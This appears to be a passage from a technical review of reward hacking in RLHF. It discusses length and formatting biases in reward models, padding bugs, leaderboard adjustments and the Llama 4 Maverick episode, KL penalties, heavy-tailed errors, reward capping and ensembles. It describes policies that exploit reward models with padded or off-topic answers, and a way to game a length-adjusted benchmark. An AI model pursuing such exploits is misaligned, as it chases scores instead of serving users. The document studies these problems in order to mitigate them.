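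Other researchers later inspected the code and reran this experiment. They found that the program cut each story to 482 tokens before passing it to the policy. GPT-4o classified 86 to 89% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the answers and the argument, but none of the story, so it couldn't check whether an argument was true and could reward only how plausible it sounded. The trained policies chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

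The researchers then gave the full story to both models. This required a language model that could read longer texts, so they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1. They also rewrote the prompts and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the reward.

The missing text explains only part of the reversal. In a further run, the researchers kept the new language model and prompts but brought back the shortened stories. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, but it no longer fell while the reward rose. Restoring the missing text therefore explains most of the improvement in accuracy, but the new model or prompts had already removed the decline.

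The original researchers replied that they had withheld the story on purpose, to imitate human judges who don't have time to check a long source, and that truncation is common in training software. The re-examination covered only one of the paper's settings and didn't repeat its tests with people. It also concerns missing text rather than padding. It is still relevant here because an ordinary setting in the code, such as a maximum length, can help produce a result that looks like a general property of RLHF.

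### Testing for padding errors

A developer can check for this kind of fault in a few minutes by scoring one response alone and again with different amounts of padding. The scores should agree apart from rounding. The GitHub user vwxyzjn, whose account also hosts the code of Huang and colleagues, published a script that does much of this check. It scores four human-written summaries with all the padding on the right, scores them again with the prompts padded on the left, and then scores two of them in a smaller batch.

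Changing only the batch size isn't enough, because some programs pad every text to the same fixed width. The last comparison in the script has this limitation, since its texts already include their padding. It is safer to add padding deliberately. If the code does average over padding, two scores for the same response at different widths also reveal the gap between real and padding values:

m − p = (score at width T₁ − score at width T₂) / (L × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂))

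The 128-token reply in the table scores 0 at a width of 256 and −0.5 at a width of 512. The formula gives a gap of 0.5/0.25, or 2, which is the value assumed at the start.

Some errors pass this test because they affect every batch in the same way. A program that always reads the score one token before the end token will give consistent scores, as will one that never adds an end token. To catch these errors, the developer should also print the token at which the program reads the score.

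### How much this can explain

No controlled study appears to have compared the same policy trained against a reward model with this padding error and against one without it. The argument that the error degrades policies therefore rests on the derivation and on reports of related bugs. The derivation is sound, but it doesn't show how often the error occurs in practice or how large it is.

There are also good reasons to doubt that this bug is the usual cause. Mean pooling over padding can't affect a reward model that takes its score from the correct single token, which is a common design. It also can't explain why outputs grew longer under DPO too, since DPO doesn't use a reward model's score.

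Huang and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Their code located the end token explicitly, kept it distinct from padding and handled unfinished responses. Their largest policies did well, and GPT-3.5 preferred the best one's summaries to the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. Yet two of their runs with 1-billion-parameter models still overoptimised. They got higher rewards than the other runs of that size, even after the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. The policies in these two runs had learned to run whole sentences together without spaces.

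## The case that people do want longer, formatted answers

Policies also write longer answers when the code is correct, and it may be right to reward this. A longer answer can include a reason, a warning or a worked step that a short one leaves out, and headings and lists help readers find the part they need. If annotators choose such answers because they are more useful, a reward model that scores them higher accurately reflects what people want, and a developer who removes that preference may make the answers worse.

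*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* splits a judge's preference into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, which does depend on length. In the paper's experiments, length affected judgements through information mass, so longer responses won because they contained more information. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, people also agreed with the reward models about most of the list pairs.

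### Telling usefulness from bias

One way to test whether a reward model is biased toward a feature is to change only that feature and keep the content fixed, as Zhang and colleagues did with bold text. If the model scores the bold version higher but readers don't prefer it, the model is biased. This method works better for formatting than for length, because changing a response's length usually changes how much information it contains.

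Researchers can also control for a feature such as length statistically. They fit a regression that predicts which response wins each comparison from the two models and the difference in length between their responses, then calculate its predictions for responses of equal length. This works on existing data, but the estimated effect of length includes the effects of anything unmeasured that accompanies it.

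Suppose voters care only about useful facts, and every extra hundred tokens adds one more. A regression that includes length but not facts will show a preference for length. Adjusting for that preference would lower the scores of longer answers, even though voters preferred them for their facts.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval's developers originally left length and style alone because people showed similar biases in the data they had analysed. Once the benchmark had a public leaderboard, it became clear that models could exploit these biases far more than they probably could with human judges. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore asked what a model's win rate would be if its responses were as long as the baseline's. They fitted

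log-odds of a win = model term + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term

The model term is the difference in general strength between the evaluated model and the baseline, and the instruction term accounts for some prompts being harder for the baseline than others. The tanh function flattens out, so a response that is three standard deviations longer gets hardly more credit than one that is two standard deviations longer. The coefficient φ, fitted separately for each model, measures how much length helped that model. Setting the length term to zero gives the adjusted win rate.

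For example, suppose a model wins 60% of comparisons, its responses are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and φ is 0.5. If we ignore differences between prompts, the log-odds of a win are 0.41, and length accounts for 0.5 × tanh(1), or 0.38, of that. The remaining 0.02 corresponds to an adjusted win rate of about 51%.

To test the adjustment, Dubois and colleagues told six models to answer either concisely or in as much detail as possible. The baseline was the ordinary answers of a version of GPT-4 Turbo. That model's own concise answers beat the baseline 22.9% of the time and its detailed answers 64.3%, so a single instruction could turn a loss into a win. After adjustment, the figures were 41.9% and 51.6%.

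The concise answers still lost after the adjustment, probably because they left out something useful. Extra detail brought almost no further gain, and in all six models the adjusted win rate rose more from concise to ordinary answers than from ordinary to detailed ones. This suggests diminishing returns, although the two instructions may not have changed length by the same amount.

The adjustment also changed the leaderboard. An older version of GPT-4, whose responses were a little over half as long as the baseline's, went from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. Snorkel's Mistral model, whose responses were 28% longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places. The biggest losses were among open models trained with RLHF, which is consistent with their having exploited the judge's preference for length.

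Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers from two unnamed models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The evidence for a real improvement is moderate (p = 0.07). Arena's votes weren't adjusted for length at the time, so the closer match suggests that GPT-4 favoured longer answers more than people did, but it doesn't show that people were indifferent to length.

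The adjustment can also be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's responses to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to shortness, so the adjusted win rate was 25.9%, compared with 3.7% unadjusted. Penalizing large values of φ reduced this to 12.2%, which was still far too high.

### Style control in Chatbot Arena

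Four months later, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena applied a similar regression to human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four features to the Bradley-Terry model behind the site's rankings, which were response length and the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. It measured each difference relative to the total:

(amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

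LMSYS compared lengths proportionally, so responses of 500 and 520 tokens count as almost equal in length, while responses of 20 and 40 tokens count as far apart. After putting the features on a common scale, LMSYS estimated coefficients of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If that scale gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, a response one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal one would win 56% of votes, and a response with the same lead in bold text would win 50.5%.

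Without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, more than three times as large as with length included. Much of the apparent preference for lists in Arena's votes is therefore associated with length, though the votes can't show whether people liked the length itself or the content that came with it.

The table gives some of the changes in overall rank.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
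|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Two small models that had ranked among much larger ones dropped in the adjusted ranking, while the leader stayed first. LMSYS acknowledged that length may correlate with real quality in ways the regression doesn't capture. For instance, explaining its reasoning may make a model's answer both longer and more accurate. The adjustment could then be unfair to models that explain themselves well.

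A 2025 follow-up by Arena also looked at emojis and tone. Neutral responses lost to very positive ones 64% of the time and to very negative ones 54% of the time. Arena suggested that some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. The style people prefer evidently depends on what they have asked for.

### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

In April 2025, a version of Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick took second place on Chatbot Arena, by then called LMArena, with a score of 1417. It was not the version Meta had released to the public. Meta's launch announcement attributed the score to "an experimental chat version". LMArena published more than 2,000 of its comparisons and said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (both statements quoted in Willison, 2025).

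According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the customised version of Llama 4 consistently wrote longer, more formatted responses with many emoticons. With style control, it fell from second place to fifth. The public version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. Meta replied that it experiments with many variants, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that LMArena hadn't specifically forbidden customised models. By September 2025, LMArena's policy was to list only generally available models.

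Length and formatting, as style control measured them, account for only a small part of the gap between second and 32nd place. Tone and emojis may explain some of the rest, since the customised version also dropped when Arena controlled for them. The customised version may also have been better at conversation in other ways. According to The Decoder, many models on the list had similar scores, so 30 places needn't mean a large difference.

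Voters preferred the customised version, which supports the view that people like such answers. But a vote on one exchange doesn't show whether the answer was correct or whether people would want the same style every day. The episode also isn't direct evidence about reward models, because neither company explained in its statement how Meta trained the customised version.

### Letting the question decide

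If the right length depends on the question, a reward model will be wrong about some prompts whether it ignores length or always favours it. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) give the example that someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old usually wants a fuller answer than someone who asks what gives garlic its spice.

Their method, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), calculates

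score = quality score + weight(prompt) × length score

The length score, the quality score and the weight each come from a small output layer on the same language model. Training pushes the length score to follow the number of tokens and the quality score to be unrelated to that number. The reward model learns the weight from the preference pairs, and the weight depends only on the prompt, so length can count for more on some questions than on others.

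Bu and colleagues compared ALBM with an ordinary reward model, a reward model trained on length-balanced data, and ODIN. Like ALBM, ODIN learns separate quality and length scores, but it discards the length score before reinforcement learning. All four used WebGPT data and Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Errors when people chose the longer response | Errors when people chose the shorter response |
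|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Removing the influence of length lowered accuracy, and restoring some of that influence brought accuracy back up. Bu and colleagues describe the last two columns as results for "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" questions, but they sorted the pairs by which response won, not by what the question needed. A model that always chose the longer response would make no errors in the first group and only errors in the second. The columns therefore measure the direction of each model's bias more than how well it interprets the question. The results for four categories of forum posts, on subjects such as baking and legal advice, are better support because ALBM's reliance on length followed the human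 pattern more closely than ODIN's did.

The researchers then trained policies with PPO. The starting policy's answers averaged 198 tokens, and training with the ordinary reward model raised this to 261. ALBM's policy averaged 228 tokens. When GPT-4o compared its answers with those of the ordinary model's policy, ALBM's policy won 37%, lost 28% and tied the rest. If GPT-4o's judgments are biased towards longer answers, that bias worked against ALBM here. The policy trained on balanced data averaged 125 tokens. It lost 45% of its comparisons and won 25%, though the same bias could explain some of those losses.

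In four further tests, with two other datasets and two other language models, ALBM was less accurate than the ordinary reward model in three, though it was more accurate than either balanced data or ODIN in all four. Bu and colleagues also found in preliminary experiments that some combinations of model and data don't lead to excessive length.

### Separating a real association from a bias

When answers can be checked, researchers can test whether length still affects the score among equally correct answers. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, did this for a critic, the additional model that PPO trains to estimate how a response will turn out. They trained one on maths problems with an answer checker, froze it, and used its score as the reward for a 4-billion-parameter policy. This critic favoured short answers, the opposite of the usual bias towards long ones.

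Across 16,384 responses sorted into ten groups by length, the critic's average score fell from 0.88 in the shortest group to 0.13 in the longest, and the share of correct answers fell from 92% to 14%. Most of the association between score and length was therefore justified. But among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, score and length still had a correlation of −0.43, which was bias. In an earlier setup, a policy trained on the raw score shortened its responses by 73% within 100 steps, and its accuracy fell by 17 percentage points.

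To correct the score, Li and colleagues measured how far each length group's average was from the overall average, once among correct answers and once among incorrect ones. They then averaged the two differences and subtracted the result from the score of every answer in that length group. For example, if short correct answers score 0.10 above the average correct answer, and short incorrect answers score 0.06 above the average incorrect one, every short answer loses 0.08. The gap between correct and incorrect answers of the same length doesn't change.

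*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* estimates the bias more simply, from the average reward of responses of similar length. This correction improved 33 reward models by an average of 3.11 points on RewardBench. But for a critic like this one, it would also subtract much of the justified association, because it doesn't separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

Li and colleagues then trained four policies with different amounts of correction. They measured the correction's strength by how much it varied among responses to the same problem, relative to the score gap between correct and incorrect answers. The full correction had a strength of 56%. The starting policy solved 21.2% of problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition.

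| Strength of correction | Training steps | Change in length | Highest accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87 | −35% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | 141 | −4% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | 220 | +13% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | 257 | +34% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

Output length increased with the amount of correction. The policy shortened its answers with no correction and lengthened them with the full correction. This change of direction is clear, but the exact figures are less certain because the runs had different numbers of steps and the test has only 30 problems.

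The full correction probably went wrong because it was an average. In the version fitted for the main experiments, the corrected score still favoured shorter answers among correct responses but longer ones among incorrect responses, so a policy that couldn't solve a problem could raise its score by writing more. By the end of the run with full correction, the average response stated its answer 68 times, up from about twice at the start.

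Li and colleagues prevented the drift by giving a reward of 1 to any response whose corrected score passed a threshold and 0 to the rest, so a response above the threshold gained nothing from a further change in length. In three runs with this rule, length stayed within 13% of its starting value for more than 300 steps. The run they evaluated more fully averaged 41.1% on four tests, compared with 41.8% for a policy trained with the answer checker.

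These results cover one small model on mathematics, and the correction relied on knowing which answers were right. When the right answers aren't known, a developer needs another measure of quality to tell how much of a preference for length is justified. The usual substitutes are human votes and language-model judgments, which may also favor longer answers.

### How a useful feature becomes harmful

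Even if people do want longer answers, a policy can make them too long. Suppose the value of an answer of x hundred tokens is x − x²/10. Value rises until the answer reaches 500 tokens, then falls, reaching zero at 1,000. If every answer in the preference data has between 100 and 300 tokens, the longer one is always better. A reward model that scores answers by length would rank every pair correctly, and its scores would match what people wanted within that range. But its score would keep rising after 500 tokens, and a policy that reached 900 tokens would produce answers no better than 100-token ones.

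Singhal and colleagues saw a milder version of this with their length-only reward. When they removed the KL penalty on WebGPT and RLCD, the answers became much longer and much of the gain in win rate disappeared.

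## Whether restraining reinforcement learning is enough

In the example where an answer's value peaks at 500 tokens, a policy that stopped lengthening its answers at that point would have gained all the value that extra length could add. This suggests that if the damage comes from optimizing an imperfect score too strongly, a developer can simply strengthen the KL penalty, stop training earlier or cap the score, without changing the reward model.

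The objection to relying on restraint is that the policy is still optimizing the same score. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge", which limits the damage a faulty reward model can do but doesn't repair the model.

### What a stronger KL penalty changes

At the optimum under a KL penalty, the log-odds between two responses to a prompt have shifted by the difference in their scores divided by β, the strength of the penalty. Doubling β therefore halves every shift but doesn't change the shifts' directions or relative sizes, so length matters as much as before compared with everything else that affects the score.

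Limiting how much training changes the model helps only if training improves the model at first. It did in Gao and colleagues' curves, so restraint would have kept most of the gain. No penalty helped in the three-reply example because training didn't improve the model even at first.

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues tried four ways of restraining PPO. They raised the KL coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12, but no higher, because larger values interfered with convergence. They scaled rewards by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation, σ. They added a term to the reward, σ × (1 − length/N), which lowers it by σ/N for each extra token. They also replaced outputs above a length limit with randomly chosen outputs from the same batch. The table shows average length in tokens and the win rate against ordinary PPO, as judged by AlpacaFarm.

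| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Ordinary PPO | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| KL coefficient of 0.12 | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Reward scaling | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72, 44% |
| Long outputs dropped | 127, 48% | failed | failed |

On WebGPT, the restrained policies' outputs were only slightly longer than the starting policy's, but no restrained policy in any setting produced shorter outputs than its starting policy. On RLCD, the stronger KL penalty didn't shorten outputs at all. Four of the twelve runs failed because the reward never rose, and none of the other eight beat ordinary PPO. Even allowing for the judge's possible bias towards longer answers, these results give no evidence that there was a better policy closer to the starting policy.

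Length also accounted for most of the remaining gains, much as before, as expected from the unchanged proportions. Reward scaling is nearly the same remedy as a KL penalty, because dividing the scores by σ while keeping β has the same optimum as keeping the scores and multiplying β by σ.

Another difficulty is that KL measures how unusual the policy's behaviour has become, and a shortcut needn't be unusual. If the starting policy uses some feature in a share p of its responses, using it every time can add as little as log(1/p) nats of KL. The starting policy in Zhang and colleagues' experiments wrote lists 27% of the time, so a list in every answer could add only 1.3 nats, far less than the 6 nats of best-of-1,000. *ARMOR* (2026) makes the same point about policies that collapse onto a few shortcuts already present in the model they are compared with. Its experiments also include a very strong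 penalty (β = 1.0), which it describes as applying equally to all deviations, so it discourages useful changes too.

Restraint could depend on where the reward model is likely to be right, and not just on how far the policy has moved from its starting point. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) derives a link between a reward model's accuracy and the flatness of the region where training ends. The method therefore adds a penalty that steers training towards flatter regions, where small changes to the policy have less effect. The paper reports a higher win rate than with a KL penalty, according to a GPT judge, and less fixation on format in maths tasks.

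### Rare responses with enormous scores

Under some conditions a KL penalty doesn't even limit how high the score can go. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the reward model's score as the true reward plus an error, and ask how much score a policy can gain for a small KL cost. The answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, or in symbols if

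e^(sx) × P(error > x) → ∞ for every s > 0

Consider a policy that behaves like the starting policy except that, with probability 1/t, it writes a response that scores above t. This adds roughly a point or more to the average score, however large t is. With p = 1/t, and q for the starting policy's probability of scoring above t, the KL cost is

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The next table works this out for a heavy tail, where q = 1/t³, and a light one, where q = e^(−t).

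| Score threshold t | How often the policy exceeds it | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.99 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can gain its extra point with almost no KL divergence from the original model by aiming at ever rarer and more extreme responses. With the light tail, the divergence needed does not shrink toward zero. Kwa and colleagues prove that under any heavy tail, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score with arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the true reward itself is light-tailed, it ends up no higher than before, because nearly all the responses are unchanged. This is more a failure to improve than a decline, but a developer watching the average score would see huge progress.

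They also prove that loosening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit if the true reward has no upper limit and the error is light-tailed and independent of it.

To see which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat version of Llama. The scores mostly looked close to a normal distribution, which is light-tailed, though Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers then searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the Llama texts, but Llama would almost certainly never write it. A model that wrote it 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02 and increase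 the KL divergence from Llama by about 13 nats.

So the loophole seems closed in these two models, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences and a light-tailed score doesn't strictly prove a light-tailed error. But light tails don't explain why policies get worse. Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall, and Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because error and true reward are not independent. Length bias is an example, since rambling can make an answer worse while leading the reward model to overrate it, even without extreme scores.

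They also doubt that training would usually find the rare exploits that incur little penalty, because the outcome depends on how the model learns as well as on which policies exist.

The choice of penalty matters when rewards are heavy-tailed. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in the probability of rare responses more heavily. One version is the logarithm of p²/q + (1 − p)²/(1 − q). With it, the penalty for the heavy-tailed exploit in the bottom row of the table would be 6.9 nats instead of 0.013. The paper proves that a fixed limit on this divergence keeps the average score finite under certain conditions on the tails. Such a limit would do little to prevent a common shortcut such as lists, for which p²/q is small.

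### Capping the score

Capping each response's score is a simpler way to close the loophole. If no response can score above 1, writing an extreme response one time in a thousand adds at most 0.001 to the average.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a smooth cap called Preference as Reward (PAR). The policy answers a prompt, the starting policy answers it too, and the reward becomes

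1 / (1 + e^(−(score of the policy's answer − score of the starting policy's answer)))

The reward is the reward model's estimate of the Bradley-Terry probability that an annotator would prefer the new answer to the one it is compared with. The first point of lead in score adds 0.23 to the reward and the sixth adds 0.004, so training pushes the policy strongly to improve at first and very little toward extreme scores.

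The main test used Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, preference pairs from UltraFeedback and a KL coefficient of only 0.005. The reward model was about 70% accurate on held-out pairs. After one pass through the prompts, the policy trained with ordinary PPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 0.1% against the model it started from. Its answers had more than doubled in length, while the reward model's score kept rising. One policy, asked for slides on computer chips in aerospace, produced a string of phrases such as "enchanting architectural mosaics". Another praised Caribbean beaches when asked to compare the prices of two holidays, and never gave the comparison.

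With PAR, the same reward model gave a win rate of 70.8%, and answers were about a third longer than at the start. Fu and colleagues got a similar but smaller benefit from simpler restraints. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's score and improved the win rate, and so did putting a hard cap on the reward.

This is the best evidence that restraint can be enough, because the same reward model, with its accuracy unchanged, produced either a useless policy or a clearly improved one. The judge was a language model, DeepSeek-V3. In a separate experiment on Anthropic's HH data, two of the researchers read 200 pairs of answers and preferred PAR's about 70% of the time, close to the automatic judge's 68.5%.

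Fu and colleagues also checked why large leads are dangerous. The reward model's estimated probability that its policy's answer was better tracked the judge's win rate up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points. Above that, the two diverged. A cap therefore removes most of the incentive to increase the lead in the range where the scores become unreliable.

Bounding the reward isn't enough on its own. One method clipped each score to within one standard deviation of the running average, and its policy won no comparisons. The limits probably rose along with the policy's scores. Reward scaling, which had shortened outputs for Singhal and colleagues, also failed. Its policy won 0.03% of comparisons and gave longer answers than ordinary PPO.

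Suppose we apply PAR to the three-reply example, with comparison answers drawn from the starting policy in their usual proportions. At β = 1, the rambling reply C ends with 3% of the probability, down from 94% without the cap, and mean quality stays at 1.06. The cap shrinks C's lead, so the reward model's error about C no longer outweighs its correct preference for B over A. But C still has the highest score, so it gains probability as β falls. At β = 0.1, C ends with 52% and mean quality drops to 0.68, and at β = 0.05 mean quality is 0.24. Fu and colleagues used an even smaller KL coefficient, so PAR probably protected their policies mainly by making them change more slowly.

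That fits the results of longer and more varied runs. Fu and colleagues mainly claim that PAR makes it less critical to stop training at the right moment. The policy stays good for longer, and its reward levels off in the same period, which gives developers a signal to stop that ordinary training curves lack. They say PAR has a limited effect on the best win rate reached during training.

Some of the benefit also seems to come from steadier estimates by PPO's critic. Very large rewards are hard for a critic to learn, and bad estimates lead to erratic updates. PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. In GRPO training of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the HH data, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% without a cap while the reward rose. With PAR it still fell, but ended near 62%. A policy trained with DPO reached about 74%. On a Qwen model that never collapsed under ordinary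 training, GRPO ended slightly better without the cap, at 84% compared with 81%.

An experiment outside language models gives another reason for caution. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) used PPO to train agents to find a key and open a door in a small grid world. The agents also got a bounded reward for relieving simulated needs that build up over time. When they had an easy action that reset those needs directly, they solved the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Because of the bound, solving the task would have earned more reward than any amount of resetting, but most agents never learned to solve it. With a penalty of 0.1 for each use of the action, they solved the task in every run. The result may not carry over to language models, which don't start reinforcement learning from scratch as these agents did. But it does show that training can settle on an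 exploit even when the reward for it is limited.

### Averaging several reward models

A developer can also limit rewards that are uncertain by training several reward models and giving a high reward only when they agree. Like the other restraints, this ensemble makes training more cautious without changing the individual reward models.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google (2023) pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then trained five reward models from each copy for each task. The 25 reward models for a given size and task were almost equally accurate on held-out data, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less. But when two reward models from different pretrained copies scored the same 16 responses, they ranked a different response first more than half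 the time.

The researchers combined scores in four ways: the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation. Bradley-Terry training leaves the zero point of each prompt's scores arbitrary, so a median or minimum would compare scores with different zero points. To prevent this, they first added a loss term that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

Suppose one of five reward models mistakenly gives an off-topic answer a score of 3, and the other four give it −1. The mean is −0.2, the median and minimum are −1, and the mean minus the standard deviation is −1.8, so every method rejects the answer. If all five make the mistake, every method returns 3.

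The differences between the methods were small, and the mean usually did as well as any other. On summaries of Reddit posts, using best-of-n and the largest reward models, a single reward model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time on average. Five reward models trained from the same pretrained copy raised this to 87.3%, and five trained from different pretrained copies raised it to 90%. Under reinforcement learning, true reward, measured by a larger T5 model, often fell with a single reward model. With five from different pretrained copies, it fell only when the reward models were the smallest size. However, the larger T5 model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, and a separate judge, PaLM 2, found more decline.

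Eisenstein and colleagues then examined the trained policies' outputs. In the dialogue task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the data had a certain list format. After training, the share was roughly 50%, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. When the researchers rewarded factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The ensemble did not prevent these changes because all its members gave high scores to outputs with these features.

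The arithmetic of averaging explains why. If each reward model's error has variance s², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the error of an average of K models has variance

s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

With ρ = 0.5, averaging five models cuts the variance to 60% of its original value, and averaging a million would only cut it to 50%. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains carry over to the true reward when the reward model is close to it on the starting policy's responses, and derives how quickly averaging achieves this. This is a good argument for ensembles to the extent that their members make different errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) adds that disagreement between judges reveals errors specific to one judge, but not errors they all share.

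When several judges share errors, training against their combined reward still exploits those errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several language models judged a policy's answers to grade-school maths problems. The combined reward was smoother than a single judge's, and accuracy improved at first. With further training, the combined reward kept rising while accuracy fell, as had also happened with a single judge.

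A developer can't learn from a larger ensemble trained on the same data that half the answers shouldn't be lists. Someone has to make that judgement, and when they do, restraint can sacrifice little performance. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO doubled the average answer length of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Rescaling the reward according to length kept the average at 1,178, and the model's score on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. The method worked because its designers already knew which feature to distrust. The preference for length may remain even when answers are shorter. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that it usually persists in the implicit reward of policies trained with a length penalty.

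## Whether removing a shortcut from the reward model repairs the policy

Developers can change the reward model so that its scores no longer depend on the shortcut, instead of restraining the policy. For length, the simplest method is to balance the training pairs, but this discards data, and on RLCD it left most of the length bias in place. Newer methods keep the data and change how the reward model learns, or correct its scores after training. In most published tests, they have led to better policies as well as shorter answers. The main objection is that the policy may then exploit some other feature that nobody measured.

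### A separate score for length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave their reward model two output layers, one for quality and one for length. Both use the same internal values of the language model, and the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss applies to the sum of their scores. Training also minimises

|correlation of quality score with length| − correlation of length score with length

This loss term reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is unrelated to length and the length score follows length exactly. Another term pushes the two output layers to use different directions in the model's internal activations. The developer discards the length score before reinforcement learning.

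The length score can fit whatever part of the labels length explains. In ODIN's test data, drawn from the OpenAssistant collection of human-rated conversations, the chosen response was longer in 66% of pairs. An ordinary reward model has to fit that imbalance with its only score, but when there is a separate length score, the score that is kept after training needs to fit less of it.

The reward models were built from the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna and trained on 22,065 pairs. Held-out accuracy barely changed, from 70.1% for the ordinary model to 69.2% for ODIN, while the rank correlation between score and length dropped from 0.42 to 0.01.

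The length bias hadn't disappeared, though. When the chosen response was the longer one, ODIN ordered 82.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 86.8% for the ordinary model. When the chosen response was shorter, ODIN ordered 45.4% correctly, compared with 39.3%. These figures imply that ODIN still scored the longer response higher in about 73% of pairs and the ordinary model did so in 78%, whereas annotators chose the longer response in only 66%. A correlation near zero is compatible with this because the training term mixes responses to many prompts in each batch.

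The policies still improved. The researchers trained them with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm that has no critic. GPT-4 judged the answers and may favour long ones, so the researchers compared policies with the same average length. ODIN's policies did better at every average length of 210 tokens or more, even though the competing policies were trained with a length penalty, a cap on rewards and more tuning. A stronger KL penalty also kept answers short in these experiments, but it lowered the policy's win score and kept the policy closer to its starting point.

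Eight students then compared answers from policies with similar average answer lengths, using 60 prompts per comparison. They preferred ODIN's answers, by a margin that grew with length. The students had been told to value directness and brevity, which might have helped ODIN if its answers were less padded. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, ODIN's policy with an average answer length of 230 tokens scored 34.6%, compared with 33.9% for an ordinary policy of that length and 32.7% for the starting policy. On three other benchmarks, ODIN's policy and the ordinary one scored less than half a point apart.

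### Borrowing answers from other prompts

With ODIN, researchers must choose in advance which feature to separate. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tried to weaken all surface features at once, including unlisted ones. They reasoned that bold text or a stock opening is a property of the response alone, while quality depends on how well the response fits the prompt.

For each prompt, they borrow the chosen and rejected responses of two other random prompts. In a pair with one borrowed response, the response written for the prompt counts as chosen, even if annotators originally rejected it. If both are borrowed, the pair is a tie. Each original pair therefore yields eight extra pairs with one borrowed response and six with two.

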